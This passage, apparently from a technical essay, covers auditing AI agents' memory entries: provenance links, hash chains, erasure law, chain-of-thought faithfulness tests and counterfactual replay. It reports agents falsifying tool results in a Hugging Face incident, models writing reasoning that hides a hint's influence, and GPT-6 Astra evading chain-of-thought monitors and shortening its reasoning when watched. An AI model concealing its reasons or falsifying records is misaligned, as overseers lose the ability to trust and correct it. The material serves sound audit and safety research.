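Joshi shows how traceability can help an engineer diagnose failures. Eywa saves the retrieved text with each answer, so its 59 wrong answers on LongMemEval-S can be sorted by cause. In 27 cases the search missed the fact, and in 12 more it found the fact but dropped it before the model answered. In another 12, the model that wrote the memory never extracted the fact. Seven questions required combining several memories, and in the last case the model had the evidence but didn't use it. Each cause needs a different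 fix, and the overall score of 88.2% doesn't distinguish between them.

*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) provides a more direct test. Besides answer accuracy on LoCoMo, it reports evidence coverage, measured against the passages that the benchmark's annotators marked as evidence. It used automated checks and a language model's audit of a sample to judge whether answers were grounded in their sources.

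The wider literature has the same imbalance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that none of the benchmarks it catalogued covers the complete chain of provenance. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability. Both surveys selected works by judgment, so they may have missed relevant research.

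Ordinary execution logs don't fill this gap, because they mostly record memory from the outside. A log can show that an agent read the staging entry and then ran its tests on a local copy, but it may not show whether the entry influenced that decision or what the entry was based on. Answer scores may not reveal the problem either, because if a planted entry affects only a few questions, a defence that removes it may barely change the average.

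### What a hash or signature proves

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the records. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing even one letter almost certainly changes that value. If software saves the hash of Monday's transcript, an engineer can compute it again on Friday and check that the two hashes match. The saved hash has to be stored where someone who might alter the transcript can't reach it, because otherwise they could replace both.

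A log can also chain its hashes together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(rᵢ)),

where rᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing, removing or reordering an earlier record changes every hash after it, including the last one, so an auditor who holds a copy of the last hash can detect the change. A digital signature adds evidence that someone with a particular private key approved that exact text.

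Neither method shows that an entry was justified. A software signature on the entry "the staging database rejects writes" stays valid even if the only evidence for the entry was one timeout.

Hashes also can't correct a record that was false from the start. Hashing the transcripts after the Hugging Face incident would have preserved the agents' falsified tool results, so the program that runs the tool should hash each result before the agent can change it.

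Protection against tampering still seems uncommon in logging and provenance systems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no mention of signing or other safeguards in the descriptions of the systems it compared. Without such protection, an outside auditor has to trust the company that kept the log.

### Storage and reading time

A thousand sessions of 200,000 tokens each contain 200 million tokens, or 0.8 GB of text at about four bytes per token. That fits easily on a cheap memory card. Ten thousand provenance records of one kilobyte each would add only about 10 MB.

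A search index can be much larger than the text it covers. Agent Zero Memory represents the meaning of each item with 3,072 numbers so that it can find related items with different wording. If a developer indexed every 200 tokens of the transcripts this way, using four bytes per number, the index would be about 12.3 GB, or 15 times the size of the text. Indexing only the entries would avoid most of this storage, since each entry already points to its passage.

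Organising memory can also use far more computation than storing it. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement in which Zep used more than 600,000 tokens to process one LoCoMo conversation, when those conversations average about 16,000 tokens. The measurement comes from the paper on Mem0, a rival product, although Zhu and Wu call it independent. Recording most provenance takes much less computation, because the software already has the session, the step and the time.

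The links don't have to slow the agent down either. Joshi keeps the detailed retrieval of evidence for audits separate from Eywa's normal search, and the normal search took about a fifth of a second on a store of 6,320 facts.

The main drawback is the time it takes to read the transcripts. The thousand sessions contain roughly 150 million words, which would take a person 10,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or about five years of full-time work. Even one session would take ten hours, but an engineer with a link to step 212 could read the timeout and the steps around it in a few minutes. A model could search the transcripts much faster than a person, but someone would still have to check what it found, as Wijk and colleagues did.

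Transcripts also contain much more private information than agents' notes. The chat message in which the administrator explains the audit might also mention a colleague's illness. A team could keep only the passages that each entry cites, but it would lose the wider history that rescued many valid entries in Liu and Zhao's study. A better compromise may be to keep full transcripts for a limited time and let fewer people read them than can read the notes.

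### Logging duties and the right to erasure

European law requires some companies to keep logs and gives people a right to have their data deleted. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that tests databases would not.

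These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to personal data in transcripts and memory files, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 17 lets people demand that a company erase their data in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that the company must keep to meet a legal obligation.

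Suppose an applicant tells a recruitment agent about an illness, and the agent writes "needs flexible hours" in its memory. The applicant later asks the company to erase this information. If the AI Act requires the company to keep a log of the event, it may have grounds to refuse to erase that log. But the Act requires records of relevant events, not a permanent copy of every conversation, so the company can't assume it may also keep the whole transcript, the memory entry and every copy.

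Provenance helps the company comply by linking the applicant's message to every entry that agents derived from it. Without those links, the company might delete the message but leave the entry "needs flexible hours" in place. Ding and colleagues warn that an operation called deletion may only change search results. Joshi designed Eywa to let a company delete a user's evidence, but has not reported testing whether the evidence is also erased from search indexes, logs and backups.

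Software can delete the text rᵢ without breaking the chain of hashes if it keeps H(rᵢ), so an auditor can still verify the rest of the log. But the hash of a short message such as "I have diabetes" can reveal its content, because anyone who guesses the message can confirm the guess by computing the same hash. To prevent this, software can add a long random value to each message before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. The remaining record may still be personal data if the company can connect it to the applicant. If the company is allowed to keep the record, an auditor could see when the message arrived and which entries depended on it, but could no longer judge whether the message justified those entries.

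## Whether the recorded reasoning was the real reason

Suppose the engineer has a complete record of the staging entry. It shows that Monday's agent wrote "the staging database rejects writes" at step 347, and it lists everything in the agent's context at that moment, including the 15:00 summary, an index of older notes and the agent's reasoning since that summary. Any of these could have produced the entry. The engineer can check the agent's written reasoning to find out which one did, but the transcript may not contain that reasoning, and even if it does, the reasoning may not give the real reason.

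### What the transcript contains

Most current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. How much of it developers get back depends on the API, the interface through which their software calls the model.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's reasoning comes back in a separate block that holds a readable summary, written by a different model, and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is empty unless the developer asks for it, and no setting returns the raw text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did return its full reasoning, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains, but the Claude 4 models replaced it with summaries.

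OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning from its GPT models either. Developers can ask for a summary. If they choose not to let OpenAI store the response, they also receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they can send back with the next request. OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do provide the full chain of thought, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

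| | Claude | GPT | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Not available | Not available | Available |
| Readable summary | On request; by default in Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | On request | Unnecessary |
| Encrypted copy | In each reasoning block | If OpenAI doesn't store the response | Unnecessary |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | Stays in context in most recent models | Stays in context by default from GPT-5.6 | Depends on the developer's software |

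The engineer's transcript could therefore contain everything the agent reasoned at step 347, but encrypted so that only Anthropic can read it. The engineer can send the encrypted block back so that Claude can continue from it. If asked to repeat their reasoning in an ordinary reply, several recent Claude models may refuse.

A summary of the agent's reasoning is easier to get but harder to interpret. If it doesn't mention the index of older notes, the agent may never have considered the index, or the summarising model may have left that part out. There may also be no reasoning to summarise, because Claude decides how much to think about each request and can skip thinking for a simple one. Saving a one-line note could easily count as simple.

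The last row of the table concerns turns within one conversation. A turn runs from the user's message to the end of the model's response and can include many tool calls. Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns helps the agent stay consistent, but that reasoning doesn't survive every compaction. For developers who compact conversations themselves, Anthropic recommends a method in which the next request contains only a summary and the new instruction. An agent that ran this way would have none of its 11:00 reasoning about the timeout left when it wrote the entry at 17:00.

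The companies can see more than the summaries. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that working without the agents' chains of thought would have greatly hindered the investigation. An engineer at another company investigating a single memory entry would normally have only the summaries.

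### Hints that change the answer

Even the raw text is useful only if it is faithful to the model's actual reasons. Researchers can't observe those reasons directly, so they usually add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In an early experiment of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the models based their answers on superficial cues in the prompt and then wrote reasoning that justified the answers on other grounds.

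Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known version. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a user's opinion, or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. They looked at cases where the model changed to the hinted answer, and calculated

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits using the hint / all changed answers.

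When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time, averaged over the types of hint. In most of these cases, then, a reader of the reasoning would not have known that the hint had changed the answer. Both models are old, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the method is still in use.

These experiments show that silence in the reasoning is weak evidence. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an old note in the index produced the staging entry. The agent's reasoning doesn't mention the old note. If the agent admits such an influence 25% of the time and never invents one, silence has a probability of 0.75 if the note was responsible and 1 if it wasn't. The engineer's estimate should fall only to

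0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 43%.

If the reasoning did mention the old note as the basis for the entry, that would be much stronger evidence.

A different test changes the reasoning instead of the prompt. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut or corrupted, the model probably didn't need that text to reach the answer. The same could be true of the staging entry if the agent chose the wording as soon as it read the summary and wrote the explanation afterwards.

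Researchers can also look for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, an engineer could ask a model, in separate runs with the same evidence, "Does staging accept writes?" and "Does staging reject writes?" If the model answers yes to both and argues persuasively each time, at least one of the arguments probably didn't determine the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions using ordinary questions without planted hints, and found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, though not entirely.

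All of these tests compare one output with another. They can show that an explanation is incomplete or unnecessary, but they don't reveal the computation that produced the answer.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

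Monitorability differs slightly from faithfulness in that it measures whether a reader can work out something about the model's behaviour from what it wrote. A chain of thought in which every sentence is true can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a fact the reader needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on the work of Guan and colleagues (2025). In some of them, the researchers add a hint or make another controlled change to the task. A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the change influenced the answer. OpenAI scores its judgments with g-mean², which combines the share of real influences it detects (TPR) and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears (TNR):

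g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that detects 80% of influences and clears 90% of uninfluenced answers scores 0.72. One that flags every answer as influenced detects every influence but clears no uninfluenced answers, so it scores 0.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length.

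The problem remained in one set of health questions, where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Similarly, a user's casual suggestion could lead an agent to record in a memory file that staging is read-only, and the agent could cite the timeout as its reason. Astra's final answers to the health questions did acknowledge the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though, so an engineer should also read what the agent told the user.

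OpenAI also asked models to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra to think about anything except the question, which was which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so the text it wrote did not explain how it reached the answer.

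These results come partly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to control or hide its reasoning. An agent that saves a note about a database normally has no such instruction and nothing to gain from hiding its reasons. But Infobae also quotes the system card as finding that, in one evaluation, simply telling Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought made it write a shorter one. A company might therefore get less informative records from an agent that knows about them.

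The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Design changes could make models' reasoning even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) covers reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the original report confused. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in steps that people can't read at all.

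### When the task needs the reasoning

A model that can answer a question immediately doesn't need its chain of thought, so the text can omit the real reason without affecting the answer. The reason is harder to omit when the model has to work something out. Many of the hints in the 2025 experiment gave the answer, so the models could use them without any written work.

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR tested this in 2025 with clues that a model could use only after several steps of reasoning. The chains of thought nearly always showed that the model had used the clue. OpenAI's system card reports a similar result. When OpenAI told Astra in tests to hide what it was doing, the model did not seem able to conceal reasoning that a task required.

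How much the engineer can trust Monday's reasoning therefore depends on which step it comes from. If at 11:00 the agent had compared error logs from three machines, ruled out a network fault and concluded that the database was read-only, it would have needed several intermediate results, and its written reasoning would probably contain them. At 17:00 it only had to turn one sentence of a summary into one line of a memory file. It could do that without any reasoning, so the engineer would learn much less from an explanation written then.

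Memory entries are awkward to audit because the step that creates an entry is usually an easy one. The more informative reasoning is likely to have happened hours earlier, before the context was compacted. If the agent also jumped to a conclusion at that earlier point, there may be no informative reasoning anywhere in the session.

### Running the step again

The engineer can change what the agent saw and observe what it does, rather than rely on its explanation. This method, called counterfactual replay, applies the logic of the hint experiments to a real session. The engineer would take the following steps to test whether the summary's sentence about staging produced the entry.

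1. Restore the context just before step 347, with the same model, instructions, tools, settings and memory index.
2. Decide what counts as the same entry. "Staging is read-only" probably should, while "one write to staging timed out" should not.
3. Run the step many times with the context unchanged, and count the runs that produce the entry.
4. Replace the sentence with neutral text of about the same length, and run the step the same number of times.
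5. Compare the two counts.

Ideally, someone who doesn't know which runs had the original sentence decides whether each new entry matches, because the engineer's expectations could otherwise affect the count.

Suppose the entry appears in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and 3 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is

18/20 − 3/20 = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.

With so few runs, the estimate is rough. Its standard error is

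√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

so an approximate 95% interval extends about 0.20 on either side, from 0.55 to 0.95. This approximation isn't very good for small samples with rates near 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which handles them better, gives about 0.46 to 0.87. On either calculation, the sentence made the entry much more likely.

The engineer also wants to know whether the entry the agent wrote on Monday depended on the sentence. If we take the two rates at face value, only 3 runs in 20 would produce the entry without the sentence. So at most 3 of the 18 entries could have appeared anyway, and at least 15 (83%) depended on the sentence. Monday's entry probably did too, though it could be one of the exceptions.

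Twenty runs of each version are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40%, the engineer would need nearly 400 runs of each version. With a context of 100,000 tokens, even the 40 runs in this example would mean processing four million tokens, so the method is best kept for the few entries that matter most.

The result concerns the summary's sentence, and the engineer may care more about the timeout behind it. Removing the timeout from the transcript wouldn't affect step 347, because it was no longer in the context. The engineer would have to replay the writing of the summary as well. If the timeout raises the chance of that sentence from 5% to 85%, and can affect the entry only through the sentence, then it raises the chance of the entry by

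0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Replaying a longer part of the session creates another problem, because the agent may call tools again and get different results. A write to staging might succeed today, for example. The engineer would have to supply Monday's recorded results instead, but the agent might try a command that has no result in Monday's transcript.

### How replay can mislead

Removing one passage can give the wrong answer about why the agent wrote an entry when two passages are each enough to produce it. For example, if the memory index already contained an old note, "staging is read-only", the agent might write the same entry from that note after the other passage was removed.

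| Left in the context | Runs with the entry |
|---|---|
| Summary sentence and old note | 18 of 20 |
| Old note only | 17 of 20 |
| Summary sentence only | 18 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 |

Two passages can each be enough to produce the same result, which philosophers call overdetermination. An engineer who removed one passage at a time would see almost no change and might conclude that neither mattered. The engineer would see the effect only by removing both.

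We can divide the effect between the two passages by averaging what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The summary sentence adds 0.85 to the rate on its own and 0.05 when the old note is already there, for an average of 0.45. The old note adds 0.80 on its own and nothing when the summary sentence is already there, for an average of 0.40. These averages are called Shapley values. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Gao (2023), which used them to measure how much individual tokens in a model's reasoning mattered. Shapley values describe each passage's influence across all the runs, but they can't show which passage the agent relied on that Monday.

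The number of combinations also doubles with each added passage. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs. In practice, an engineer would group passages that make the same claim and remove each group together.

Missing context is harder to deal with. If nobody saved Monday's version of the memory index, the engineer can't remove the old note or even know that it was there. The unchanged runs in step 3 provide a partial check. If the restored context produces the entry in only 4 of 20 runs, something important may be missing, although Monday's entry could also have been an unlikely output. But a high rate doesn't prove that the context is complete, because the remaining passages may be enough to produce the entry. If Claude Code has already deleted the transcript, the engineer has no context to restore.

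Even with every file, an engineer may be unable to reuse the encrypted reasoning. On several recent Claude models, changing an earlier message invalidates all the reasoning blocks after it. According to Anthropic's documentation, this prevents people from reusing reasoning from one set of instructions under another, possibly hostile set. Depending on the settings, the API either returns an error or drops the affected blocks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models also drop reasoning that follows an edit, though deleting a whole item doesn't by itself cause this.

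If the API drops the later reasoning blocks only from the edited version, the engineer can't tell whether the missing sentence or the missing reasoning changed the result. The engineer can fix this by adding a third set of runs that keeps the original sentence but omits the later reasoning. Comparing this set with the edited runs shows the effect of the sentence, and comparing it with the untouched runs shows the effect of the later reasoning.

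This later reasoning would be a problem even without the restriction. If it repeats that staging doesn't accept writes, removing the summary sentence leaves the same claim in the context, and the entry may appear as often as before.

Replay also requires the original model. Once a developer retires it, the engineer can run the test on a successor, but that only shows what the successor would have written. The successor may also be unable to use the old reasoning. For example, no other Claude model can read the reasoning blocks of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so switching from either to a model outside the pair discards them. A team using an open-weight model can avoid these problems by keeping a copy of the weights and the software that ran them.

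### Reading the model's activations

Replay uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the weights can also study its activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. Transcripts don't normally include activations, but anyone with the weights and the exact text can recompute them by running the text through the model again. That text must include the raw reasoning, not just a summary of it.

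Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal activity. The researchers identified patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how some patterns led to others. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, they found an internal step that computed the square root of 64, which matched its written working. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written working reported a calculation, but they found no sign of one in the activations. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

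The last case is the most relevant to memory. A transcript would show a calculation followed by an answer, but the activations showed that the suggested answer came first. If researchers applied such a method to the staging entry, they might find that the old note determined the wording and that the agent then added the timeout to justify it.

The researchers worked with very short prompts, and even then they captured only part of the computation. A person needed several hours to understand one prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent's context can be thousands of times longer. Because the researchers analyzed a simplified replacement for the model, they also had to confirm their findings by changing activations in the real model and checking that the output changed as predicted.

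Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant to make activations easier to read. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activation, though it can still contain false details. The engineer could test a description such as "the agent is relying on an earlier note" by removing the note in a replay and checking whether the entry changes.

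Most companies can't use these methods on an agent that runs on Claude or GPT, because only the developer has the weights. A team using an open-weight model could try them.

### Testing the writer of a memory

The memory studies by Liu and Zhao and by Jiang and colleagues also removed or replaced text to see what changed, but only after a model had written the entries. Neither study removed a passage from the model's context beforehand and counted how often the model still wrote the same entry.

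That experiment would be fairly simple to run on an open-weight model. Researchers could give it a few hundred recorded sessions, let it write notes, and ask which passage each note was based on. They could then rerun the sessions, removing the cited passage in one set of runs and an uncited passage of similar length in another. If the citations identify causes, notes should disappear much more often when the cited passage is removed. The same runs would show how often a note survives because an older memory entry contains the same claim, which is when a good citation is most likely to mislead an engineer.
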